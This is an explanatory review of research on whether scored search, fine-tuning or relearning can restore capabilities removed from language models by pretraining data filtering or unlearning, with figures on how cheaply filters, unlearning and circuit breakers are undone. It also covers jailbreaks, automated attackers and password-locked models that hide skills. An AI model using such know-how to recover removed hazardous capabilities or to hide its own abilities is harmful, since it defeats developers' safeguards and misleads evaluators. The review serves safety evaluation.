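# Can feedback-driven search rebuild capabilities that data filtering removed?

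## What data filtering is and what feedback-driven search is

Data filtering means removing text, images or sequences on a chosen subject from a model's training data before training starts, so that the model never learns the subject. AI developers use it mainly to keep models from learning things they consider dangerous, such as how to make biological weapons, and from producing material they do not want, such as violent pictures. They filter the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage in building an AI model. In pretraining, a developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make it better at predicting the next word. Most of what a language model can do with chemistry, French or football comes from this stage.

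Feedback-driven search is a loop that proposes outputs, inputs or weight changes, scores them, and keeps or reinforces the best. For example, a programmer might have a model write versions of a function until one passes the tests, or a chatbot company might train its model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such loops often get results that a model would not give on a first attempt. If a developer filters a subject out of the training data, can enough trying, scoring and selecting bring it back, and if so, where does the missing information come from?

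Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to study the removal of dangerous knowledge, but models small enough for their budget show too little of it to measure. So they removed medicine instead and tried to keep biology. They trained language models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages stripped of medical content. From here on, "target domain" means the subject or behaviour to remove, in this case medicine, and "filtered model" means a model pretrained from scratch on data without the target domain. When asked about health, their largest filtered models often give confident but nonsensical answers, such as one that begins "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

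### Where each method leaves the knowledge

A developer who wants a chatbot that gives no medical advice usually chooses a cheaper option than filtering, which is to pretrain on everything and then train the model to refuse. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes this approach for unsafe requests. The model is pretrained on a general-purpose corpus and then trained on demonstrations of correct refusals. It is also given a standing reminder of the safety policy, and filters screen user inputs. Refusal training for medicine would leave all of the model's medical knowledge in its weights. A user can get at that knowledge by finding the right wording (a "jailbreak") or by training the model a little further.

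Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it. RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford used for comparison, pushes the model's internal activity on medical papers towards a random direction while holding its activity on ordinary books in place. When they trained the unlearned model on medical text again, its prediction error dropped steeply almost at once, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. Such a quick recovery is what one would expect if much of the knowledge had survived unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a consistent remark by earlier researchers that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain intact.

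A model trained on filtered data should lack the removed capability entirely. A blog post on EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* argues that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with something it never learned. OpenAI had already made a practical case for filtering in 2022, in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a post about an image generator. OpenAI's engineers chose to remove too much data rather than too little, because they could teach the model more later but would find it much harder to make it forget. However, once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can teach the model what the filter removed.

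Data filtering mostly consists of deciding which documents to remove before pretraining. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to score every document for harmfulness, dropped those above a threshold, and pretrained from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more of the targeted material but also more harmless chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues started with a keyword list, which takes less compute. Most documents passed, and a classifier checked only those with two or more listed terms. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the list caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

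Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. In one variant, they replaced medical tokens with a blank placeholder. In the other, they left medical tokens visible as context but did not train the model to predict them. The second variant keeps sentences coherent, but Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the model may still form some internal representation of the medical terms it sees.

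No filter of this kind removes everything it targets. It can misjudge ambiguous words such as "virus", which is a medical term in some articles and a computing term in others. Some text with no medical content still improves a model's medical ability. Models can also learn a surprising amount from the little that gets through. Rathi and Radford recount that the developers of GPT-2, an early language model, trained it on English documents that still contained a few French phrases, and could later get basic French out of it. How much a good filter removes has to be measured, but "absent from the data" is better read as "mostly absent".

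Filtering a tendency (a disposition to behave in some way, such as flattery or abusiveness) is a different problem from filtering knowledge or skill. A filter can keep the word "catheter" out of pretraining data, but it can't keep out the words that make up an insult because, as Rathi and Radford point out about toxic language, the same words appear in harmless contexts.

### The loop and its four forms

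Every feedback-driven search repeats a cycle in which it proposes one or more candidates, a scorer rates them, and the search selects the best or updates something so that the next candidates improve. The scorer can be a person, a test suite, a laboratory experiment, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how people would rate an answer.

The simplest form of feedback-driven search is best-of-n, in which the model gives n answers to one question and the loop keeps the answer that the scorer rates highest. In the medical example, a physician might read a hundred answers about a child's fever and keep the one that is right. This process doesn't change the model, so its next answer will be no better on average than its first.

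Evolutionary search keeps the best few candidates from each round, makes altered copies of them, scores those, and repeats. The candidates may be prompts, computer programs or the numbers from which an image generator starts. Because each round begins from the survivors of the last, the search can reach outputs that the original prompt would practically never have produced. Testers of safeguards use a closely related method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers that probe the model, read its replies and adjust their approach over several turns. OpenAI counts the model as having withstood n attempts only if every one of them fails, so the attacker needs only one success, much as in best-of-n.

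User ratings fit the scheme a little awkwardly because they specify who scores the answers, not how the scores are used. A user who presses "regenerate" until a good answer appears is doing best-of-n by hand. The same user's thumbs-up may also enter a training set, where it changes the model for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow for training on human feedback. Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between answers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to users' settings, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

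Fine-tuning on rewards or preferences changes the weights directly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the scorer returns a number, and the training step makes high-scoring attempts more probable. In preference fine-tuning, someone marks the better of two answers, and training makes that answer more probable. Reinforcement learning in its usual form can only strengthen what the model itself has produced, so it has nothing to strengthen if no attempt earns a reward. But a preference pair can contain an answer that a doctor wrote, so the training data can include medical knowledge that a filtered model lacks.

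| Form of search | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The choice among outputs | Repeated queries |
| Evolutionary search | Usually the input: the prompt, the starting numbers, or an earlier attempt fed back in | Many queries and a scorer that is cheap to run |
| User ratings | The choice among outputs; the weights too, if a developer trains on the ratings | A chat window for the user; the training process for the developer |
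| Fine-tuning on rewards or preferences | The weights | The weights themselves, or a service that fine-tunes on request |

Anyone with an account and a usable scorer can run the feedback loops that need only queries. If the model's weights are published, they can run the other loops too. Developers run feedback loops as well as attackers. They routinely train models on rewards or preferences after pretraining, so a filtered model released as a product would normally have been through a feedback loop already.

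### What "recovery" can mean

Suppose the model trained without medical text answers a medical exam question correctly after such a loop. This could have happened in at least three different ways, and people who disagree about whether search "recovers" a filtered capability often have different ones in mind.

A filtered model may still have the capability that the filter was meant to remove. Elicitation is drawing out a capability that a model has but does not show by default, as with GPT-2's French. In a medical model, for example, a few hundred sentences about insulin could have slipped past the classifier, so that the model gives the right answer once in five hundred tries. Coverage is the probability that a model gives to successful answers before any search, and search can raise a small coverage to a respectable success rate. In this case the filter leaked, and a test with more tries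 would have revealed the leak before the search did.

The model may instead have assembled the answer from what the filter left. Rathi and Radford tried to keep biology, and a model that knows biology, some chemistry and arithmetic has many of the building-block skills of medicine, meaning the separately testable steps that a task needs. It might work out why a dehydrated patient feels faint from how the kidney handles salt and water. But it cannot work out the brand name of a drug, or which of two treatments did better in a trial, because those facts do not follow from anything else. Assembly should therefore recover more in domains that are mostly reasoning than in domains that are mostly arbitrary fact, and medicine has plenty of both. A stricter filter could block assembly, but only by removing biology that the developer meant to keep.

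The remaining possibility is that somebody supplied the content, most simply by putting a document in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues, whose target domain was hazardous biology, wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Training on medical articles also supplies content, but it puts the content in the weights instead of the prompt.

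The scorer can also supply the missing knowledge. If a model guesses at random on each question of a four-option medical exam until the answer key marks a guess correct, its final score will be 100%, even though all the medical knowledge came from the key.

The scorer can add only a limited amount of information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and picking the best of n answers carries at most log₂ n bits, which is under seven bits for a hundred answers. A page of a medical textbook carries thousands, so ratings are a very inefficient way to supply arbitrary facts. This doesn't limit what the loop can achieve to the same degree, because seven bits may be plenty to pick out an answer the model could already produce. A large gain from sparse feedback therefore points towards elicitation or assembly.

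Real cases will mix these. A filtered model might draft diagnoses using the biology it knows while a physician's ratings reject the bad drafts, and no one could tell from a correct final answer how much each contributed. To separate the contributions, researchers need to sample the model heavily before the loop starts to estimate coverage, and also test each building block separately and record what the scorer already knows at that stage.

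Telling these cases apart matters because they carry different risks. Someone who must already have the answer key gains little from a model that can be steered to the answers. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which a person could use without the model. But if the capability was only hidden, or could be assembled, a novice with an automatic scorer might get something they did not have before. That possibility bears directly on any safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable) that uses an inability argument, which rests on the claim that the model cannot do the harmful thing.

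### Which developers filter, and what they disclose

To filter DALL·E 2's training data, OpenAI trained classifiers to detect graphic violence and sexual content. It started with a few hundred examples per category, added human labels for the hard cases, and ran the classifiers over hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI removed roughly 5% of the data and acknowledged that most of the removed images broke no rule. The filters also reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% but "man" by only 6%, so OpenAI reweighted the remaining data to compensate. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes an extended version of these filters whose targets include some hate symbols.

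Disclosures about language models are less detailed. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, in 2025, it wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. The models still trained on the remaining half, so gpt-oss is at best partly filtered in the sense used here.

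OpenAI's statements about its closed models have become vaguer on this point. For GPT-5, OpenAI mentioned safety classifiers that help keep harmful or sensitive content out of the data. The data section of the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra mentions a filtering pipeline, but lists only personal information as something the pipeline reduces. The training summary that OpenAI published for the EU that month is slightly more detailed. It describes more than ten trillion tokens of text "filtered for quality and safety", and lists keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers among the tools OpenAI may use against illegal content. It does not specify which subjects OpenAI filtered or how much it removed.

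Anthropic's research staff published the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues on removing CBRN weapons material, but the company's product documents describe filtering only briefly. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and Anthropic (2026) uses the same phrase for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic does not name a filtered subject in either document. It treats all these models as able to give meaningful help with known chemical or biological weapons, and relies on safeguards other than filtering to block that help.

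*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey by the governance research institute GovAI, lists pretraining data filtering and post-training as the two safeguards that developers build into the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no developer who mentioned filtering gave precise details of what it had removed, how, how much, or how it had checked the result. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents from autumn 2026 don't give these details either, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether material on any particular subject was filtered out of the pretraining data for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Useful evidence has to come from research models for which someone has published both the filter and the result, such as the 1.8-billion-weight medical models.

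## How much filtering removes and how fast retraining restores it

O'Brien and colleagues, in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, give the fullest public description of a filter and its effects. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific and instructional material. One model was trained on all the data and the others on filtered versions of it. The training was otherwise identical, so any gap in the models' knowledge of hazardous biology comes from the filter.

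### From keyword list to filtered corpus

The filter started from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had labelled as stand-ins for hazardous biology. A language model extracted about 6,000 terms typical of such papers. A program then searched more than 400 million documents for these terms, using ordinary processors and no AI model. The search cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents straight away.

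The classifier handles documents that a word search can't sort correctly, such as a page on hospital hygiene that mentions pathogens several times. O'Brien and colleagues built it by training a small language model on 198,184 examples to tell hazardous biology from general biology and from everything else. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the models.

At any classifier threshold, the filter drops some harmless documents (false positives) and lets through some documents on the target domain (false negatives). O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. Their strict version, which used only the keyword list, also removed 9.36% of the documents in the final stage of training, while a milder version that used the classifier in that stage removed 4.96%. Given the size of the corpus, the strict version must have removed more than 30 million documents,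 over a thousand for each paper used to define the target, and most of them are very unlikely to have been hazardous.

False negatives are harder to count, because someone has to search the remaining data for them. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) did this in *Opt-In Art*, where they wanted to train an image generator without art. From a collection of captioned photographs, they removed 4.7% by searching the captions for keywords, and another 16.7% that a model for comparing images with words scored as too similar to art-related terms. That left 9.11 million photographs, and they inspected 10,000 by hand. About 0.7% still contained artwork, mostly sculptures, installations and logos, compared with 3.15% before filtering. If the sample is representative, some 65,000 such images remained in the training set. None of the 10,000 showed a painting, but a sample of that size can't rule out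 a rate of 3 in 10,000, or about 2,700 paintings in the full set.

### Documents or tokens

A document filter keeps or drops each text as a whole, but medical knowledge is scattered in small pieces. When Rathi and Radford checked their training corpus token by token, they found medical tokens in about 77% of the documents. Their document classifier flagged 18%, so at least 59% of the documents would have passed a document filter with some medical text in them. Only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so the filter also removed about as much non-medical text.

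To filter tokens instead, Rathi and Radford first needed labelled examples of medical and non-medical tokens, which didn't exist. They created them by applying a sparse autoencoder to an existing model, Google's Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They chose 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" counts as medical, not just "catheter".

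Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads text in both directions, because the words that show what "virus" means often come after it. The classifier's predictions still differed from the labels on about 11% of tokens.

Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random and found that even a small rise in its error rate made the filter much weaker. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, and they tried removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Larger models could still learn most of the permitted subjects from what was left, although the most aggressive filters made models worse at everything. At every setting they tested, a token filter harmed performance in biology less than a document filter that removed as much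 medicine.

### What the filtered models no longer knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models "closed-book", so the models answered from their weights with no document in the prompt. The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,200 four-option questions on background knowledge related to biological weapons. The questions themselves are not dangerous. Guessing gives a score of 25%, and the unfiltered model scored just over 50%.

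Always picking the longest answer on this test scores 46%, so a model could look well informed without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. For the first, they removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they showed the model each answer separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it. The filtered models scored near chance on the first version, which is multiple-choice, and at chance on the second. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The only exception O'Brien and colleagues mention is a slight drop for the strict filter on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

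Not every filter removes this much. When Chen and colleagues filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the chance baseline, so the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The two tests differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the effect of filtering evidently varies considerably.

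Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers also asked the models common health questions and had another language model grade the answers. By its grades, token filtering made the answers ten to twenty times less correct, and document filtering reduced correctness by less.

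### How to read a 7,000-fold slowdown

Exam scores have a floor. A model that knows almost nothing about medicine and a model that knows nothing at all both get 25%. To see differences below that floor, Rathi and Radford measured loss, the standard measure of prediction error, on medical research articles. They then converted the loss into a "compute slowdown":

slowdown = C(filtered) ÷ C(unfiltered)

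C(filtered) is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C(unfiltered) is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text.

The number comes from their curve for unfiltered models, which plots medical loss against training compute and is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The largest model trained with medical tokens removed has 1.8 billion weights. On the curve, unfiltered models reach the same medical loss with about 1/7,000 of the compute that model used. For document filtering, the fraction is about 1/30.

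Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Rathi and Radford trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, so compute grows with the square of the number of weights, and a 7,000-fold difference in compute corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in model size. With token removal, then, a model with 1.8 billion weights predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. With document filtering, it does about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights, which is a much smaller handicap but still a serious one.

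This arithmetic also shows that the matching point for token removal lies beyond the end of the measured curve, because the smallest model in the series has 61 million weights. The larger figure, 7,000, seems to come from extrapolating the curve, so it is less reliable than the broader finding that token removal does far better than document filtering.

Rathi and Radford found that, by the same measure, a developer who starts filtering only 40% of the way through training loses about nine-tenths of the effect. They also found that the slowdown grows with model size, because unfiltered models get better at medicine as they grow and filtered ones improve more slowly. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) saw the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Their paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, is mainly about storing each sensitive subject in a part of the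 model that the developer can switch off, but they also trained filtered models for comparison. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on everything else.

None of this shows how much training it would take to undo a filter. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that very little medical content got through. Someone who wanted to restore the model's medical capability would train it on medical text rather than repeat pretraining on the filtered data.

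### Putting the data back

Researchers call the recovery of removed knowledge through further training "relearning", and measure it by how much data or computing it takes. O'Brien and colleagues searched for prompts and internal activations that might draw the knowledge out of their filtered models. They also retrained the models on the papers behind the exam questions for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than in any earlier work they surveyed. They report that the filtered models improved but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end.

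Circuit breaking is a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to scramble the model's processing of hazardous text. In the same test, a small amount of retraining brought a circuit-broken model back to the level of an unprotected one. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the safeguard. Training on those articles did not restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if little of it remained.

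O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is a lot of training in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. In a blog post about the study, they add that they don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data, but they do expect that data to be expensive. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that good retraining data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. They concede that nobody has worked out how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well it works.

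Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs took about ten hours on a single high-end chip, or $50 of computing. They conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the filtered models still fell short of the unfiltered one after the $50 run, but closing the remaining gap would probably not cost much more. If the estimates for the data are roughly right, the data costs hundreds of times as much as the computing.

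Medicine seems to come back far more easily. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much text as the model that had gone through unlearning, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. Most of filtering's advantage over unlearning in this experiment therefore came from token filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues' filter works on documents.

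Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a version of this test in *DETER* with models of up to 1.03 billion weights. At the largest size, the document-filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after 100,000 tokens of medical articles (about 75,000 words), while the token-filtered model needed 230,000 tokens.

Glarou and Jaggi tried to improve on filtering by briefly training the model, at regular intervals during pretraining, to get worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents. Restoring the capability then took 2.09 million tokens of text, about 20 times as much as with document filtering alone. They point out that this is still a small budget, equal to 0.010% of the tokens used in pretraining.

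Much of the 3,000-fold difference between the 100,000 tokens that were enough and the 305 million that were not probably comes from how each team defined recovery. Matching another model's average prediction error on medical prose is easier than answering questions about particular facts. The unfiltered medical model was also not very hard to match, because it had learned medicine from educational web pages and had no special training on research articles. Some of what the filtered model learns in its first 100,000 tokens must be how such articles are written. Matching the unfiltered model's loss therefore does not show that the filtered model could now pass the licensing exam.

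Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, mainly studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids as chatbots learn from sequences of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting others. Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost that rose with model size but stayed below $80. Scale, an AI data company, had already reported with several research partners that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover it.

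The image generator trained without art needed the least data of all. Ren and colleagues chose 17 artists and trained a small add-on to the model for each, using between 9 and 50 paintings. People who compared the results found them about as close to the artists' styles as pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was pretrained on millions of artworks, with the same kind of add-on. Pretraining on art still helped with a different style-transfer method, which scored 0.47 for similarity to the artist on Stable Diffusion and only 0.22 on the art-free model.

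| Study | What the filter removed | What retraining used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text on hazardous biology | 305 million tokens of scientific papers | Still behind the unfiltered model on exam questions |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical documents | 0.10 million tokens of medical articles | Level with the unfiltered model in predicting medical text |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Up to 1.3 billion tokens of viral sequences | Level with the unfiltered model in predicting viral proteins |
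| Ren and colleagues | Paintings, drawings and other art | 9 to 50 paintings per artist | About level with an art-trained model, according to human raters |

### Why the price varies so much

How hard a filter is to undo depends most on how easy the missing data is to get. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding sequences out of their $80 figure because most of the relevant ones are public. Paintings by well-known artists are on museum websites. For hazardous biology, somebody had to pay experts to collect and label the papers, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. This difficulty is the strongest reason to think that filtering can keep a capability out of a model. But someone has to compile such a dataset only once. Researchers who register can already get the collection of papers behind WMDP. If a similar collection of truly dangerous material leaked,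 the next person to retrain a model would pay only for the computing.

Filtering also removes less capability when the target domain overlaps more with what the model may still learn. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, leaving out some topics. A model that had never read a story about a deadline predicted such stories as well as the unfiltered model had after 65% of its training. That is a slowdown of about 1.5 times, compared with thousands of times for medicine. Stories on other topics teach a model nearly everything it needs to predict a story about a deadline, so the filter removed very little.

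An artist's style is a similar case. Ren and colleagues traced which training images had contributed most to some of their generated pictures. For one picture in the style of Matisse and one in the style of Lichtenstein, these were ordinary photographs. The model had already learned shapes, colours and scenes, and a couple of dozen paintings were enough to teach it how one artist treats them. By contrast, an exam on hazardous biology tests hundreds of separate facts. Learning one of them from a paper helps little with the rest, so retraining has to cover many of them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge like this, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity.

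The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to restore. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, the cost of recovery rose from under a dollar for the smallest models to about $80 for the largest. In Rathi and Radford's study, larger models needed less retraining relative to the compute used in pretraining. Among Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models, the one with 113 million weights needed 130,000 tokens of retraining and the one with 1.03 billion needed 100,000, although the larger model had been pretrained on about nine times as much text.

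Larger models learn more from each example, but filtering leaves them with a bigger gap to close. In the protein models, the second effect was stronger. The results may differ partly because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while larger models got more in the two medical studies.

No one has published these tests on a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights, but they allowed only about 0.5 million tokens of retraining per subject, and they expect that much more retraining would partly restore what filtering removed. Maiwald and colleagues think cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. They may be right, but the highest cost they measured was less than the price of a textbook.

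### What a search would have to match

Someone who retrains a model already has the text, sequences or pictures that the filter removed and can train on them directly, whereas a feedback-driven search returns only scores. If each of the 100,000 tokens that brought Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model level carried two bits that the model couldn't have predicted, a physician giving one bit per verdict would have to mark at least 200,000 answers right or wrong to provide as much information. At one answer a minute, that would take nearly two years of full-time work. Even this estimate assumes that the model is right about half the time, because a predictable verdict carries almost no information.

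Search has one advantage over retraining in that it needs no dataset. O'Brien and colleagues' best argument for the durability of filtering is that good data is expensive. A test suite that checks whether a program sorts a list correctly contains no explanation of how to sort, yet it can distinguish working programs from broken ones thousands of times an hour. Where such a scorer exists and good training text doesn't, search could avoid the expense that makes filtering durable. A fair test of any search on a filtered model would report how many scored attempts it took, how much the scorer cost, and how much of the removed data would have produced the same improvement through retraining.

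## Hidden or absent: evidence from unlearned and password-locked models

Many reports of models regaining removed knowledge are about unlearned models, so they are weak evidence about data filtering. Unlearning usually hides knowledge that the weights still hold, and a little fine-tuning can uncover it. A filtered model never learned most of the target domain, so fine-tuning has to teach the missing material.

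Whether a capability is hidden or absent matters even more for feedback-driven search, which can use scores to bring out a hidden skill far more easily than to build a missing one. An experiment in which search restores a capability, or fails to, is hard to interpret without knowing which it was at the start.

### What counts as absent

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition for facts. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949 and the training data reflects that. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should be the same in both worlds, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, the condition is

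I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

A perfect filter meets this condition for an arbitrary date, because the weights can't depend on something that appears nowhere in the training data. But the definition only covers facts that are practically impossible to guess, so it excludes a medical conclusion that a model could work out from the biology left in its training data.

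*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser standard for skills. Under this standard, a model has a capability if it performs well on some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Absence is hard to prove this way because someone may later find a better prompt.

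Ordinary questions are a poor test under either definition. An unlearned model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is on. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models, using questions in several logical forms. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one method removed 63.5% of the original accuracy on questions that chain facts together, but only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Sampling many answers to the same question can also reveal knowledge that a single answer doesn't show.

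Four other tests can separate hidden knowledge from absent knowledge more reliably.

| Test | If the knowledge comes back | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the target domain, alongside a model that never learned it | Something survived, if it comes back faster than the other model learns it | Little of use survived, provided the model can still learn other things |
| Retrain on some facts and ask about unrelated ones | The weights held the facts asked about | The facts are absent, or the model hides each one separately |
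| Retrain on text about something else | The weights held the knowledge | Weak evidence of absence, since more text or closer text might work |
| Train a decoder to read the model's internal activations | The activations carry the knowledge, if the same decoder fails on a model that never learned it | That decoder can't find it, but a better one might |

### Timing the relearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed how misleading a model's outputs can be. They pretrained one model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. The second is thus a filtered model, with Korean as the target domain. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two behaved almost identically.

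When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same thing happened with small arithmetic models when the target domain was multiplication and division. Before this training, the two models in each pair produced nearly indistinguishable outputs, but only one still had the skill in its weights.

Quick relearning is hard to interpret without a comparison model that never learned the target domain. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned image generators on a few pictures of the missing concept, such as a parachute. Some generators recovered the concept quickly, and the researchers concluded that unlearning had only suppressed it. They may be right, but Ren and colleagues' art-free generator also picked up an artist's style from at most 50 paintings. Relearning speed alone would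 barely have distinguished Rathi and Radford's document-filtered medical model from their unlearned one.

In *Lost but not erased*, a speech recognition study with unusually good controls, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) investigated why people adopted abroad as small children keep traces of a birth language they can no longer speak. They trained speech recognisers with 109 million weights on one language, then switched abruptly to another. In the main example, the model received 8,400 training updates on German before the switch to French.

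After 4,000 updates on French, the model predicted the next piece of a German sentence correctly 25.9% of the time. It would have scored 25.4% with its representation of the audio shuffled, so it was no longer getting anything useful from the German speech. By the end of training it scored 93.6% on French, about the same as the 93.7% scored by a model trained only on French.

Plantinga and colleagues then trained the models on German and counted the steps each needed to reach 70% accuracy. The model with early German training needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than a model that had started with English, a language related to German. Early English training therefore saved less than 2% of the steps compared with French alone, so nearly all of the advantage from early German training came from German itself.

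Some of the model's German survived, but relearning the language still took about 86% of the work of learning it from scratch. Long training on French seems to have erased far more than unlearning usually does. "Hidden" and "absent" are better understood as two ends of a scale.

To locate the traces, the researchers swapped groups of layers between the models and repeated the relearning. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the four layers closest to the audio, which handle acoustic features more basic than recognisable speech sounds. The remaining traces were therefore closer to sensitivity to the sounds of German than to knowledge of German words.

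Slow relearning can also mislead, because some unlearning methods are designed to make later fine-tuning slow or difficult, which Deeb and Roger point out would make hidden knowledge look absent. Unlearning may also damage the model as a whole. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) put a language model with 6 billion weights through 100 rounds of aggressive unlearning. Its accuracy on the removed text fell from 78.9% to zero and returned to only 2.1% after retraining on that same text. But its accuracy on text it was supposed to keep also fell to zero and recovered to only 1.8%, so the failure to relearn can't establish whether a particular piece of knowledge is gone.

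### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

One weakness of retraining on the target domain as a test is that the new text may teach the facts being tested. Deeb and Roger avoid this by choosing unrelated facts. One of their datasets lists major twentieth-century events and the years they happened. They make a model unlearn all of the events, retrain it on 628 of them and test it on the other 157. Knowing the year of the first Moon landing doesn't help a model date the founding of the World Health Organization, so any improvement on the 157 must come from what the weights already held.

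They ran this test on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, after each of three unlearning methods. The test covered the historical dates, general exam subjects, and a version of the WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. They limited the unlearning so that it reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%. After retraining, the unlearned models' accuracy on the held-out facts was more than 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

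That ratio makes the recovery look slightly better than it was. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model that guessed every answer would have a recovery rate of 31%. But 88% is much too high to be guesswork, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

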